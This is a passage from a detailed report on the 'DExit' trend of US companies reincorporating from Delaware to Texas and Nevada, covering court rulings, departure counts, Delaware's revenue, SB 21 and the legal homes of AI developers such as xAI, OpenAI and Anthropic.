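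A listed company that moves must also keep making the same disclosures to investors under federal securities law. Moving doesn't change which state AI laws apply to a company either, so SB 53 would still apply to Anthropic if it exchanged its Delaware charter for a Texas one.

### The Tripadvisor case

Tripadvisor's shareholders tried to hold its board and controlling shareholder liable for leaving Delaware. Gregory Maffei led Tripadvisor's parent company, which gave him control of a majority of the votes at Tripadvisor. In 2023 the boards of both companies proposed moving to Nevada. According to Morris James (2025), a Delaware law firm, the boards had received presentations explaining that Nevada law made it harder to sue directors and controlling shareholders. The other shareholders voted overwhelmingly against the move, but Maffei's votes were enough to pass it.

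Some of those shareholders sued, claiming that Maffei and the directors had used the company to protect themselves from future lawsuits, harming the other shareholders. They wanted the court to apply Delaware's strictest test, entire fairness, under which the defendants must prove that both the process and the terms were fair. The companies wanted the business judgment rule, under which a court presumes that directors acted properly. The choice of test often decides a case, because a suit under the business judgment rule usually ends before the shareholders can question witnesses.

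Vice Chancellor Travis Laster of the Court of Chancery sided with the shareholders in February 2024, letting them continue to seek damages under the stricter test, though he would not block the move. He reasoned that the right to sue has value to shareholders, and that weakening it benefits the people they might sue.

The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling a year later, in *Maffei v. Palkon*. It accepted that a move could reduce directors' liability but held that this benefit was too hypothetical to trigger the stricter test. Maffei would benefit from Nevada law only if he later did something that shareholders could have sued over in Delaware. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Chancery Court, Holds Business Judgment Review Applicable* (2025) adds that the shareholders had not identified any existing or threatened lawsuit that he was trying to escape.

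Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Applies Business Judgment Rule to Clear-Day Approval of Reincorporation* explains that the stricter test may still apply if a company moves to avoid litigation that is already pending or threatened. "Clear-day" means that no such lawsuit was pending or threatened when the board decided. Suppose a controlling shareholder sells his own struggling business to the company at an inflated price, investors threaten to sue, and he then uses his votes to move the company to Nevada. The investors would have a much better case against the move than Tripadvisor's shareholders did.

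The Court's distinction is a sensible way to identify a concrete benefit, but it gives minority shareholders little protection on a clear day. They may value their right to sue because they can't predict when they'll need it. Tripadvisor's minority shareholders voted against giving it up and lost. After that, they could object only by suing or selling their shares.

The ruling matters most at companies with a controlling shareholder, who can win the vote and now has less to fear from a lawsuit. The law firm Holland & Knight predicted in *Delaware Supreme Court* (2025) that most moves would now survive a challenge and that more companies might leave. The ruling would not have helped Archer, which had trouble getting enough votes.

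### Tesla's Texas forum bylaw

A move can also affect lawsuits that shareholders have already filed. On 17 April 2024 Tesla announced that it would ask shareholders to approve its move to Texas, along with a bylaw requiring them to bring derivative suits in Texas courts. Shareholders filed three such suits in Delaware over the next eight weeks, the last one hours before the vote on 13 June.

Two of the suits concerned Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. The shareholders, who included Rhode Island's public pension fund, accused Musk of taking an opportunity that belonged to Tesla when he founded xAI, and of hiring Tesla employees to work there. One suit also alleged that he had diverted microchips from Tesla to xAI and his social network. The third suit accused him of selling Tesla shares on inside information.

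Tesla's old bylaws required shareholders to bring derivative suits in Delaware and were still in force when all three groups sued. The shareholders argued that the court should apply the bylaws in force when they filed. On 13 April 2026, in *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation*, Vice Chancellor Bonnie David of the Delaware Court of Chancery disagreed and dismissed the suits in favour of Texas. She reasoned that shareholders have no permanent right to a particular court, because they know a company can amend its bylaws. Tesla had also announced the change before anyone sued, and shareholders approved it before the defendants had appeared in court.

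The shareholders also relied on section 266, which says that a conversion does not affect liabilities from before the move or the law that applies to them. David found that the bylaw changed only where the shareholders could sue. Tesla had conceded that Delaware law would decide whether Musk breached his duties before the move. A Texas judge could therefore have to apply Delaware law to the claims about xAI.

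The shareholders feared that they would still be worse off, because Tesla would argue for less favourable Texas rules. Their concern is reasonable. A Texas court might, for example, treat the 3 percent minimum shareholding as a rule of procedure and apply it even to claims that Delaware law otherwise governs, and most pension funds own far less than 3 percent of Tesla. David declined to compare the two states' laws, quoting the Supreme Court's view in *Maffei* that courts are "ill-equipped" to do so. She noted that the shareholders had not shown that Texas courts would deny them a fair hearing.

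Her ruling does not let a company escape a lawsuit it is about to lose. Tesla's lawyers agreed that enforcing a new bylaw might be wrong if the parties and the court had already put time and resources into a case, and a company usually has to object to the choice of court at the start. In an older Delaware suit, a shareholder had won a challenge to Musk's $56 billion pay package before Tesla proposed its move. Delaware's courts kept that case even after Tesla adopted a Texas charter, and the Delaware Supreme Court eventually overturned the order cancelling the package on appeal.

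## How many companies have left Delaware, and which

Analysis Group counted 33 public companies that moved their legal home out of Delaware between 1 January 2024 and 1 July 2026, the largest of which was Tesla. The count includes only companies worth at least $250 million when they moved, and excludes pending moves, moves that were a by-product of a merger, and SPACs, which are shell companies that raise money on the stock market to buy a private business.

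Analysis Group also reports five moves into Delaware and a net loss of 27 companies, but 33 departures minus five arrivals is a net loss of 28. It probably left out one arrival, since six would give a net loss of 27. Jetley and Mulford's *DExit*, the firm's first article on the subject, already reported five arrivals by June 2025, and NL Industries moved from New Jersey to Delaware in the first half of 2026.

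| Period | Left Delaware | Moved to Delaware | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 and 2023 | 1 | 5 | +4 |
| January 2024 to June 2025 | 16 | 5 | −11 |
| July to December 2025 | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| January 2026 to 1 July 2026 | 12 | 1 | −11 |
| Total since January 2024 | 33 | 6 | −27 |

The figures for late 2025 are what remains after subtracting the other periods from the totals, assuming six arrivals.

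At least one more company, Texas Pacific Land, has left since July. Its move in November brings the total to at least 34 by early December 2026. Energy Transfer and three related businesses, together worth about $89 billion, announced moves from Delaware to Texas in July, according to A&O Shearman's *Beyond DExit* (2026). They are partnerships and a limited liability company, so a count of corporations would exclude them. Including them would bring the total to at least 38.

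Other counts include small companies or proposals that shareholders rejected. Foley & Lardner found that between January 2024 and March 2026, about 49 Delaware corporations asked shareholders to approve a move. In 2025, shareholders approved 21 moves at meetings and seven by written consent. ISS, a proxy advisory firm, listed 18 proposals to leave Delaware and 10 to move there in the first half of 2025.

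Texas has overtaken Nevada as the main destination. ISS's list of 18 departures includes 12 to Nevada and only one to Texas, but seven of the 12 companies that Analysis Group counted in early 2026 went to Texas. Law360's *More Companies Look To Leave Delaware For Texas In 2026* (2026) reported in June that 17 companies had sought to move from Delaware to Texas that season and investors had approved 11 of the proposals.

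A&O Shearman overstates the shift. It says Texas attracted 26 proposals in 2025 and had passed that number by mid-April 2026. But Glass Lewis' *The State of US Reincorporation in 2025* (2025) found only two Delaware companies proposing to move to Texas that spring, and Nolledo, Wenger and Wendt, in *The State of US Reincorporations*, found two more in the second half of the year. Foley & Lardner counts 26 proposed moves by Delaware companies to all destinations, so A&O Shearman may have attributed the whole total to Texas.

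### Departures compared with the companies that stayed

In mid-2025, 2,686 of the 4,297 companies ISS covered, or 62.5 percent, had Delaware charters. Analysis Group counts 3,579 American companies worth more than $250 million on the two main stock exchanges. If 62.5 percent of those also have Delaware charters, that makes about 2,240 companies, and the 33 departures over two and a half years equal 1.5 percent of that number.

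The departures look more serious by value. The nine largest companies to leave were together worth about $1.16 trillion when they moved, and Tesla accounted for half of that. Spotlight Delaware (2026) describes a widely shared headline that put the combined value of departing companies at $3 trillion. The headline came from Newsmax, whose parent company also left Delaware.

Delaware caps its franchise tax, so the state loses no more from Tesla's departure than from a much smaller company's. If all 33 companies had been paying the $250,000 maximum, Delaware would lose $8.25 million a year. That is less than half a percent of the $1.85 billion in business entity taxes reported for fiscal 2025 in the Delaware Division of Corporations' *2025 Annual Report*.

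Delaware had 2,287,728 business entities at the end of 2025, including 425,765 corporations. That year, 334,461 new entities formed there, 15 percent more than in 2024. Wolters Kluwer (2026), a company that handles business filings, puts the number of new entities slightly lower, at 329,796. Most of the new entities were limited liability companies, but 74,716 were corporations, an increase of 28 percent.

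At that rate, Delaware gains 33 new corporations about every four hours. Most of them are private, so their number is weak evidence of what large listed companies want. Verstein's *An Update on DExit, from the Corporate Census* compares Delaware with other states using a database of about 100 million company formations. It finds that about 30 percent more Delaware corporations formed in 2025 than in 2024, while the rest of the country had no significant increase. The rise began before Delaware legislators announced their 2025 changes to corporate law, so Verstein doubts that those changes explain it.

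In 2025, 74,716 corporations formed in Delaware, but the total rose by only 24,005, so roughly 50,700 must have dissolved, merged, lapsed or moved away. The annual report does not count the moves separately, so it does not show how many private companies left.

New corporations bring in much less money than large ones. Delaware expects growth in the number of corporations to add $13.6 million in revenue, or about $570 for each additional corporation. Replacing the revenue from one company that paid the maximum tax would take about 440 new corporations. Business entity taxes were lower in fiscal 2025 than in fiscal 2023, and Rick Geisenberger, a former state finance secretary, called two flat years in a row unprecedented during such a strong stock market. The 33 departures are too few to explain the drop on their own.

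### Why sources disagree about new listings

Delaware's share of public companies could also fall if young companies incorporated in another state before going public. Estimates of its share of newly listed companies vary widely, mainly because analysts count different companies.

| Source | Period | Listings counted | Delaware's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis Group | 2025 | Companies with American charters worth over $250 million, without SPACs | 77% |
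| Delaware Division of Corporations | 2025 | US listings, no further rules given | Nearly 70% |
| Houlihan Lokey | 2025 | Companies that went public, no further rules given | Just under 62% |
| Analysis Group | First half of 2026 | Same as for 2025 | 87% |
| Ben Edwards | First half of 2026 | All 200 listings, including 112 SPACs | About 29% |

*DExit* (Jenkins 2026), a blog post for corporate lawyers, reports the figures from the investment bank Houlihan Lokey, which put Nevada's share of 2025 listings at nearly 17 percent and Texas's at just under 4 percent. After Delaware's share, that leaves about 17 percent for other states and perhaps foreign countries. If all of those companies were foreign, excluding them would raise Delaware's share to about 75 percent, close to Analysis Group's figure. Analysis Group also excludes companies below a minimum size, which probably raises Delaware's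 share because small companies may be more likely to choose Nevada.

Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, told a state budget panel that the vast majority of newly listed companies without a Delaware charter had incorporated abroad, particularly in the Caribbean. But in Houlihan Lokey's data, Nevada and Texas account for more than half of the listings by companies incorporated outside Delaware. She may have been using a different set of companies.

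SPACs cause an even larger difference. According to *IPOs* (2026), Edwards, a law professor, found that 109 of the 200 companies that listed in early 2026 had incorporated in the Cayman Islands. But SPACs often change their legal home when they buy a business. Nolledo and colleagues found that, of ten reincorporation proposals in late 2025 that were part of a merger or similar deal, eight were for moves to Delaware. Including SPACs therefore lowers Delaware's share of listings but can raise the number of companies moving there.

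Delaware companies accounted for only 7 percent of listings by value in the first half of 2026, mostly because SpaceX listed as a Texas company at a valuation of $1.77 trillion. The next four largest companies to list all had Delaware charters, including Cerebras Systems, a Californian maker of AI chips. Anthropic's listing alone could reverse Delaware's low share if it lists as the Delaware company described in its October filing.

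Both measures lag behind founders' preferences. Jetley and Mulford point out that companies usually choose their legal home years before they go public, so a startup that chose Nevada in 2025 because of the publicity about DExit might not appear in the listing figures until the 2030s.

### Founders and controlling shareholders

Most of the largest companies to leave Delaware have a powerful founder or controlling shareholder, which is how many accounts describe DExit as a whole. The table lists the nine largest that left between January 2024 and July 2026.

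| Company | New legal home | Value when it moved | Largest voting shareholder | Headquarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Texas, June 2024 | $582 billion | Elon Musk, 22% | Austin, Texas |
| Dell Technologies | Texas, June 2026 | $258 billion | Michael Dell, 78% | Round Rock, Texas |
| Coinbase | Texas, December 2025 | $68 billion | Brian Armstrong, 49% | None; most staff work remotely |
| Roblox | Nevada, May 2025 | $59 billion | David Baszucki, 61% | San Mateo, California |
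| The Trade Desk | Nevada, November 2024 | $58 billion | Jeff Green, 49% | Ventura, California |
| Simon Property Group | Indiana, May 2025 | $53 billion | Vanguard, 14% | Indianapolis, Indiana |
| Datadog | Nevada, April 2026 | $46 billion | Two founders, 30% together | New York |
| Affirm | Nevada, July 2025 | $22 billion | Max Levchin, 45% | San Francisco, California |
| Samsara | Nevada, May 2026 | $18 billion | Two founders, 77% together | San Francisco, California |

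Six of the nine companies had a shareholder with more than a third of the votes, which is Delaware's threshold for control. Tesla and Datadog were below that threshold, but their largest voting shareholders, Musk and Datadog's founders, ran the companies. Only Simon, which owns shopping centres, had an investment firm as its largest voting shareholder.

Controlling shareholders are less common among smaller and more recent movers. Jetley and Mulford found that 10 of the 16 companies that left by June 2025 had one. Six of the 12 movers in early 2026 did: Dell, Samsara, Liberty Media, Voyager Technologies, Resolute Holdings and Dream Finders Homes. Half is still high, because most large American listed companies have no controlling shareholder. BlackRock, an investment firm, was the largest voting shareholder at FirstCash and at ArcBest, a trucking company, where it had 15 percent.

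Glass Lewis, another proxy advisory firm, reports a sharper change. Companies with significant or controlling shareholders made 55 percent of reincorporation proposals in spring 2025 but only 29 percent in the second half of the year. These percentages include moves between other states. They probably understate the role of controlling shareholders, because they leave out moves approved by written consent, such as Coinbase's.

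Companies with a controlling shareholder may leave Delaware more often because that shareholder has more to gain, since many Delaware lawsuits concern deals between a company and its controlling shareholder. These companies can also win the vote more easily. Michael Dell and the investment firm Silver Lake had enough votes to guarantee Dell's move, which won 97 percent approval (Revell, 2026, *Dell shareholders approve legal move from Delaware to Texas*). Other boards may want to leave just as much but never propose it because they expect to lose the vote. The companies that moved are therefore an unreliable guide to which companies want to leave.

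Texas Capital Bancshares, a Dallas bank with no controlling shareholder, tried to move its incorporation from Delaware to Texas. The proposal failed in April 2026 after the proxy advisers ISS and Glass Lewis recommended voting against it. The bank blamed their "ill-informed influence" and said it would try again. According to the Society for Corporate Governance (2026), the two advisers generally opposed moves to Texas that year, while the three largest index investors, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, judged each proposal separately.

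That opposition does not always decide the vote. *DExit* (2026), a blog post summarising an analysis by the law firm Vinson & Elkins, describes three widely held companies that proposed moving to Texas in 2026, two of which succeeded. In the second half of 2025, shareholders rejected four reincorporation proposals, all for moves to Nevada.

Boards' stated reasons for leaving mostly concern corporate law and its costs. Nolledo and colleagues found that 81 percent of proposals in late 2025 cited a state's legal environment, 50 percent cited Delaware's taxes and fees, and 38 percent cited the risk of lawsuits. Only a quarter cited business operations. Coinbase was a partial exception because it praised Texas's support for cryptocurrency as well as the state's corporate law.

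### Californian companies that changed only their charters

Roblox, The Trade Desk and Affirm kept their headquarters in California when they became Nevada companies, as did Dropbox in 2025. Samsara changed its charter without leaving San Francisco. Tesla moved its headquarters from Palo Alto to Austin in 2021, more than two years before it left Delaware.

In 2024, Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047 would drive developers out of California. In July 2025, it moved its main business, AH Capital Management, from Delaware to Nevada, according to Mayer Brown's *Reincorporation Considerations*. It kept its offices in Menlo Park, California. Bloomberg Law's *Delaware Incorporation Is Still Popular Among IPOs* (2025) reports that the firm moved because it was concerned about the Delaware Court of Chancery's decisions.

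Andreessen Horowitz also urged the startups it invests in to consider leaving Delaware. Analysis Group's count leaves out private companies, so it does not include the firm's own move and would not include moves by those startups. Patibanda-Sanchez says that Delaware is still venture capitalists' first choice and that the standard documents they rely on require Delaware law. That gives a startup a practical reason to stay, even if one of its investors prefers Nevada.

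In late 2025, Google co-founder Larry Page converted several of his business entities from California to Delaware ahead of a proposed California wealth tax. *Reassessing "DExit"*, by Gerber, Carroll and Forsten, cites the conversions as a sign of confidence in Delaware. But Page was restructuring his holdings because of a tax on wealthy individuals, so his choice is weak evidence about where a company with public shareholders would want to settle disputes.

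### How share prices reacted

A company's shares should fall when it announces a move to Texas or Nevada if investors think they will lose valuable rights, and rise if they expect fewer wasteful lawsuits. SMU Corporate Governance Initiative's *Cross-firm empirical evidence* (2026) tested both predictions on companies that had announced moves by 30 April 2026.

The researchers used the previous 240 trading days to estimate how each company's shares usually moved with the market, then compared the shares' performance on the announcement day with what that estimate predicted. On average, shares in 47 companies did 0.22 percent worse than predicted. On the day companies disclosed the outcome, shares in 31 companies did 0.16 percent better than predicted on average. Neither result is statistically distinguishable from zero.

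The study's sample was too small to reliably detect an average change of less than about 1.1 percent, and earlier research on corporate governance typically finds effects of 0.2 to 0.5 percent. For a company as valuable as Dell, 0.5 percent is about $1.3 billion, so investors could care a good deal about these moves without the study detecting it.

The data also had errors. An early version attributed a 37 percent fall in Sonoma Pharmaceuticals' shares to its planned move, but the shares fell on the day the company announced a sale of new shares at a discount. It disclosed the move three days later, when its shares fell 2.6 percent. The researchers had not yet verified the announcement dates for 30 of the 49 companies they were tracking.

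The study's published averages can't all be right. They are −1.11 percent for 19 companies bound for Texas, −1.66 percent for 25 bound for Nevada, and −0.22 percent for all 47 companies. For the overall figure to be correct, the other three companies would have had to gain an average of about 17 percent. The study may have combined figures from different versions of its data. It is some evidence against a large and consistent reaction, but its exact averages deserve little weight.

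SMU Cox Corporate Governance Initiative's *Methodology* (2026) separately examined ExxonMobil, which announced in March 2026 that it would move from New Jersey to Texas. The paper compared Exxon's shares with a weighted group of other energy companies that had closely tracked them beforehand. Exxon's shares did 0.02 percent better than the group on the announcement day. The difference was bigger on 92 of 100 random earlier days.

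Even with this more careful test, the effect could plausibly range from a loss of about 1.5 percent to a gain of the same size, or roughly $8 billion either way. Exxon also had no controlling shareholder and was not leaving Delaware, so its result may not apply to a company like Dell.

### Legal homes of frontier developers

Analysis Group names none of the large frontier developers among the companies that left. xAI could not have left Delaware, because Musk incorporated it in Nevada in March 2023, almost a year before a Delaware judge cancelled his pay package at Tesla. It was originally a public benefit corporation but had dropped that status by May 2024. In March 2025 it combined with X, Musk's social network, under a new Nevada parent company.

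SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in February 2024, two years before it became an AI developer. The move came about two weeks after the pay ruling and five months before Musk announced that the company's headquarters would leave Hawthorne, California. Analysis Group counted SpaceX only as a new listing because it was private when it left Delaware.

xAI's former shareholders have owned SpaceX shares since SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, so Texas law governs any dispute they have with SpaceX's board, even if xAI keeps a Nevada charter. A&O Shearman reports that SpaceX requires shareholders to own 3 percent of its stock before they can bring a derivative suit. At SpaceX's listing valuation, that stake is worth about $53 billion. SpaceX also requires investors to take securities class actions to arbitration, a requirement that would be harder to defend under Delaware law.

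OpenAI and Anthropic are still incorporated in Delaware. OpenAI has an unusually strong reason to stay, because reincorporating elsewhere could reopen the questions about its restructuring that it spent a year settling with Jennings and Bonta.

Anthropic's reasons are less clear. Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust under Delaware law, and the trust can choose some of the company's directors. Moving to Texas or Nevada would not automatically end that arrangement, but lawyers would have to check that it still worked. Investors in Anthropic's planned stock-market listing are also more familiar with Delaware law.

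Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a founder with majority voting control, which seems to be the most important difference between them and Dell, Roblox and Samsara. A founder of either AI company could not approve a move alone and would have less reason to want protection from lawsuits against controlling shareholders. Meta does have such a founder, and *Is "DExit" real?*, by Hoggatt, Litowitz and colleagues, mentions it among the companies reportedly considering a move.

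## How Delaware, Texas and Nevada changed their laws to compete

Delaware caps its franchise tax, so losing Meta alone would barely affect the state's budget. But legislators worried about how many other companies would follow, and within eight weeks of a January 2025 report that Meta might leave, they had rewritten some of the state's most important rules on lawsuits against controlling shareholders. Texas and Nevada passed competing laws by the end of May.

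### What Delaware could lose

Incorporation brings in about 30 percent of Delaware's general revenue. The figures in the table come from *Background Detail for the Preparation of the June 2026 General Fund Revenue* (2026) by DEFAC, the council that prepares the state's official revenue forecasts. Fiscal years end on 30 June.

| Revenue, in millions of dollars | Fiscal 2025, actual | Fiscal 2026, estimate | Fiscal 2027, estimate |
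|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate franchise tax, after refunds | 1,304.2 | 1,316.0 | 1,334.0 |
| Tax on limited liability companies and partnerships | 522.1 | 575.0 | 712.6 |
| Business entity fees | 171.4 | 185.0 | 179.5 |
| Fees from lenders registering claims on companies' property | 32.5 | 35.0 | 33.0 |
| Total | 2,030.2 | 2,111.0 | 2,259.1 |

The total for fiscal 2025 is roughly $1,900 per resident and 30 percent of the $6.69 billion in net general revenue that a separate DEFAC (2026) worksheet lists for that year. In October 2026 the state expected just over $7.46 billion in fiscal 2027 (Bouthier, 2026, *Delaware's latest revenue forecast shows boost to budget bottom line*), so the share should stay about the same. Officials often give a higher share. Delaware News (2025), the state government's news service, put the revenue at roughly $2.2 billion, or more than a third of the budget. Estimates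 near 20 percent count only the corporate franchise tax.

Nearly all the revenue growth expected in fiscal 2027 comes from a tax increase. In May 2026 Governor Matt Meyer signed a bill raising the annual tax on limited liability companies and partnerships from $300 to $400. The Caesar Rodney Institute, a Delaware policy group, argues that the state raised the tax to make up for a business that has stopped growing, since DEFAC expects franchise tax revenue to stay flat through fiscal 2028. But that revenue could stay flat even if large companies remain in Delaware, because those already paying the maximum don't pay more as they grow.

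A tenth of Delaware's franchise tax is $130 million a year. To lose that much, the state would have to lose 520 companies paying the $250,000 maximum, many times the number that have left. But Delaware has no sales tax, and Spotlight Delaware reported that its leaders credit the incorporation business with making that possible. They had good reason to worry about a trend of departures, even if no single company mattered much.

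### The Tesla pay ruling

In 2018 Tesla's shareholders approved stock options for Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, worth up to $56 billion if Tesla met ambitious targets. Richard Tornetta, who owned nine Tesla shares, sued. On 30 January 2024 Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick, who heads Delaware's Court of Chancery, ruled for him and cancelled the options.

Musk held only 21.9 percent of Tesla. As Hoggatt and colleagues explain, McCormick found that he had still controlled the negotiations over this particular deal. She therefore applied entire fairness, the strict test at issue in the Tripadvisor case, and decided that Musk and the directors had not met it. Several of the directors who negotiated with Musk had close ties to him, and Tesla had not properly disclosed those ties before shareholders voted.

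Musk wrote on X, "Never incorporate your company in the state of Delaware," and moved SpaceX and Tesla to Texas within five months. Tesla's shareholders approved Musk's stock options a second time in June 2024. In December, McCormick ruled that the new vote could not restore them and awarded Tornetta's lawyers $345 million.

Companies had other complaints about Delaware's courts. In February 2024 a vice chancellor struck down much of a contract that gave the founder of Moelis, an investment bank, a veto over many board decisions. Legislators amended the law that summer to allow such contracts. In April 2024 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled in *In re Match Group* that companies needed more safeguards to protect deals with a controlling shareholder from lawsuits. Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026) names that decision as one source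 of the uncertainty legislators were trying to end in 2025.

### From the Meta report to SB 21

The Wall Street Journal reported on 31 January 2025 that Meta was considering reincorporating outside Delaware. Executives were looking at several states, including Texas, but a spokesperson said Meta had no plans to move its headquarters out of California, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta discusses reincorporating its business outside Delaware* (2025).

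CNBC (2025) obtained records of Meyer's response. On Saturday 1 February, less than two weeks after taking office, the governor met online with legislators and with lawyers from firms that had represented Meta, Musk and Tesla in shareholder disputes. The next day he invited Meta's corporate secretary and one of its senior policy staff to a second meeting. In an interview on Monday, he said he was weighing changes to how Delaware handles business disputes (Bloomberg Government, *As Musk and Ackman Snub Delaware, Governor Looks at Court*, 2025).

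Legislators introduced Senate Bill 21 (SB 21) on 17 February. Its main sponsor, State Senator Bryan Townsend, had attended the Saturday meeting. The House passed the bill 32 to 7 on 25 March, and Meyer signed it the same night, according to Bloomberg Government's *Delaware Corporate Overhaul Signed Into Law by Governor* (2025).

A council of the state bar association normally drafts Delaware's corporate law. This time the main drafters were Lawrence Hamermesh, a retired law professor, and two former judges, William Chandler and Leo Strine. Hamermesh told Fortune (2025) that he and Governor Meyer thought the state had to act "very promptly". Meyer had invited Chandler, whose firm advises companies on governance, to the second meeting. Strine's firm, Wachtell Lipton, was representing Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and controlling shareholder, in another matter. A lawyer at Richards, Layton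 & Finger, which represented Tesla in the pay case, wrote the final text.

Opponents saw these connections as evidence that the companies had written their own law. Richards Layton denied it and told Bloomberg Government that no client had influenced its help (*Musk Appeasement Gambles Delaware’s Corporate Golden Goose*). Hamermesh said the lawyer in question did not work on the pay case. Experienced corporate lawyers in a state of about a million people will often have clients affected by a bill, so the connections alone prove little. Skipping the council is harder to excuse, because its review would have given shareholders' lawyers a chance to object before the bill reached legislators.

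The public record of the contacts is incomplete. On the day the bill passed, someone requested all emails since late January in which the governor's staff mentioned Meta, McCormick or two related terms. The governor's office released some with redactions and withheld the rest. Delaware's *Attorney General Opinion No. 25 IB36* (2025) found this lawful, citing legal privilege and an exemption for legislators' emails.

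Walmart came up in the discussions as well as Meta. Semafor's *MAGA offers corporations cover to flee Delaware* reported that a small group of corporate lawyers had told legislators that Walmart might leave. Semafor's sources were unsure how serious Walmart was but said that the warning had helped to prompt the bill. Spotlight Delaware reported a statement in which the former judges wrote that companies "in many industries and many regions" were considering moves.

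Representative Krista Griffith, who sponsored the bill in the House, said, "Our goal is to have companies stay here, not leave here," according to WHYY's *Delaware Gov. Meyer signs corporate law overhaul legislation*. In Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s War on Delaware Spurs Bill to Hang On to Businesses*, one defender said the changes were a response to major law firms and their clients, not to Musk, who had already moved his companies elsewhere. He said lawyers had recommended some of the changes more than a decade earlier.

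The threat of departures therefore clearly affected when Delaware acted, and the sponsors say it was why they acted at all. Meta's influence on the bill's contents is less clear. Companies had objected to the *Match Group* ruling for months, and a bill addressing those objections would probably have looked much the same without Meta.

### What SB 21 changed

Suppose a founder with 60 percent of the votes sells his company an office building for $500 million. After *Match Group*, the company could be confident of avoiding the entire fairness test only if both a committee of independent directors and a majority of the other shareholders who voted approved the sale. Under SB 21, approval by either group is enough. The company still needs both approvals if the founder wants to buy out the other shareholders and take it private.

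The change matters because a committee of directors is usually easier to persuade than thousands of investors. If the committee approves the building purchase after a proper review, the other shareholders may never get to vote on it. If the company meets the law's conditions, a court also cannot award them damages or block the sale for breach of duty, according to Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026).

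SB 21 also defines a controlling shareholder as one who has a majority of the votes, the right to choose most of the board, or at least one third of the voting power and enough influence over management to act like a majority owner. Musk's 21.9 percent would fall short, so Tornetta could not make the same argument about a similar pay package at a Delaware company today, however closely the chief executive controlled the negotiations.

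Shareholders also lost access to many company records. Investors who suspect wrongdoing can demand documents before they sue, and they often need to, because a judge will dismiss a complaint that lacks specific facts. They sometimes obtained directors' emails and texts this way. SB 21 generally limits them to formal documents such as board minutes and the materials directors received for meetings. A post published by the University of Oxford (2026) lists the exclusion of directors' and officers' communications among the law's main changes. Shareholders will now find it much harder to uncover a questionable deal that directors arranged by text message if the minutes don't reveal it.

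Meta stood to benefit from both changes. CNBC reported that shareholders had been using records requests to investigate the company and could have gone on to claim billions of dollars in damages. The new rules covered past conduct unless investors had sued or requested records by 17 February. Representative Frank Burns said that two such investigations of Meta could continue but that investors could no longer sue over the findings. The House rejected his amendment to prevent this.

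### How the courts ruled, and what Meta did

An investor in Clearway Energy, a renewable power company, challenged SB 21 while suing over the company's deal with its controlling shareholder. He argued that legislators had taken away the Court of Chancery's constitutional power to do justice between the parties and had wrongly cancelled investors' existing claims. Clearway's lawyers replied that the law set a framework for deciding claims for breach of duty and did not abolish them, according to Insurance Journal's *Delaware High Court Upholds Elon Musk-Led Overhaul of State’s Business Law* (2026).

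Delaware hired Wachtell Lipton to help defend the law for a flat fee of $100,000. Spotlight Delaware noted that the firm had charged Twitter $90 million for four months' work on its sale to Musk. A law professor told the newspaper that Wachtell probably saw the case as a service to its corporate clients, who included Zuckerberg. Delaware also hired Potter Anderson, which had represented Zuckerberg too and gave the state a 30 percent discount.

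On 27 February 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously upheld SB 21 in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*, rejecting both of the investor's arguments (Reed Smith, *Delaware Supreme Court upholds constitutionality of SB 21*). The Court of Chancery can still hear these cases, but in many of them it must now apply a rule that favours the defendants.

The same court had restored Musk's options two months earlier, in December 2025. The justices disagreed about whether Musk had breached his duties, so they ruled only on the remedy. They held that cancelling the options was too extreme because it left him unpaid for six years of work. They awarded one dollar in damages and cut the lawyers' fee to about $55 million. *Open for Business* (Bell, Kristy and colleagues) presents this ruling, *Rutledge* and a reversal in the Moelis case as steps that protect Delaware's pro-business reputation. A court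 can have good legal reasons for such decisions, so they are weak evidence that the justices were responding to companies leaving.

Meta had not moved by July 2026. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes and could have approved a move without other investors, so he either decided against it or put it off.

SB 21 is a plausible reason Meta stayed in Delaware, but Meta has never said so. In July 2025 Zuckerberg and other Meta directors also settled a long-running shareholder suit over the misuse of Facebook users' data. Insurance Journal's *Meta Investors Settlement With Zuckerberg Takes Heat Off Delaware* (2025) says the suit had drawn attention to the state's courts. Coinbase and Dell still left after the law passed, and lawyers disagree about how much it helped. David Berger, who advises Silicon Valley boards, told Anderson for *The race for corporate America* (2026) that it was too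 early to tell because judges were only beginning to interpret the law.

### What Texas and Nevada offered

The judges on Texas's new Business Court each have at least ten years' experience in complex business law. In the court's first year, litigants filed 192 cases and the judges issued 42 written opinions. In one early case over whether investors had been forced to sell their stakes too cheaply, a judge held eight hearings and wrote five substantial opinions within nine months.

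Texas Senate Bill 29 (SB 29), passed in 2025, wrote the presumption in directors' favour into the state's business code. It also lets listed companies, and private ones with at least 500 shareholders, require a minimum holding of up to 3 percent to bring a derivative suit. Nevada's Assembly Bill 239 (AB 239) followed in the same month and added protection for controlling shareholders. Under Nevada law, directors and officers are generally liable only for fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of law.

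| | Delaware | Texas | Nevada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock needed for a derivative suit | No minimum | Up to 3 percent, if the company adopts the rule | No minimum |
| Deals with a controlling shareholder | Approval by independent directors or by the other shareholders usually protects the deal | Challengers generally have to prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers | Courts presume the deal is fair if disinterested directors approved it |
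| Court | Specialist court with 12-year terms | Specialist court with two-year terms | Business divisions with elected judges |
| Juries | None in the Court of Chancery | The company can require shareholders to give up a jury | The company can require a trial without a jury |

Nevada has the weakest court of the three. Its legislators want a dedicated business court with appointed judges, but they must approve the plan again in 2027 before voters can decide on it. Meanwhile, the state has started a pilot programme. Nevada's low fees attract smaller companies. Anderson cites Sonoma Pharmaceuticals, which said it paid Delaware about $200,000 a year and would pay Nevada $650.

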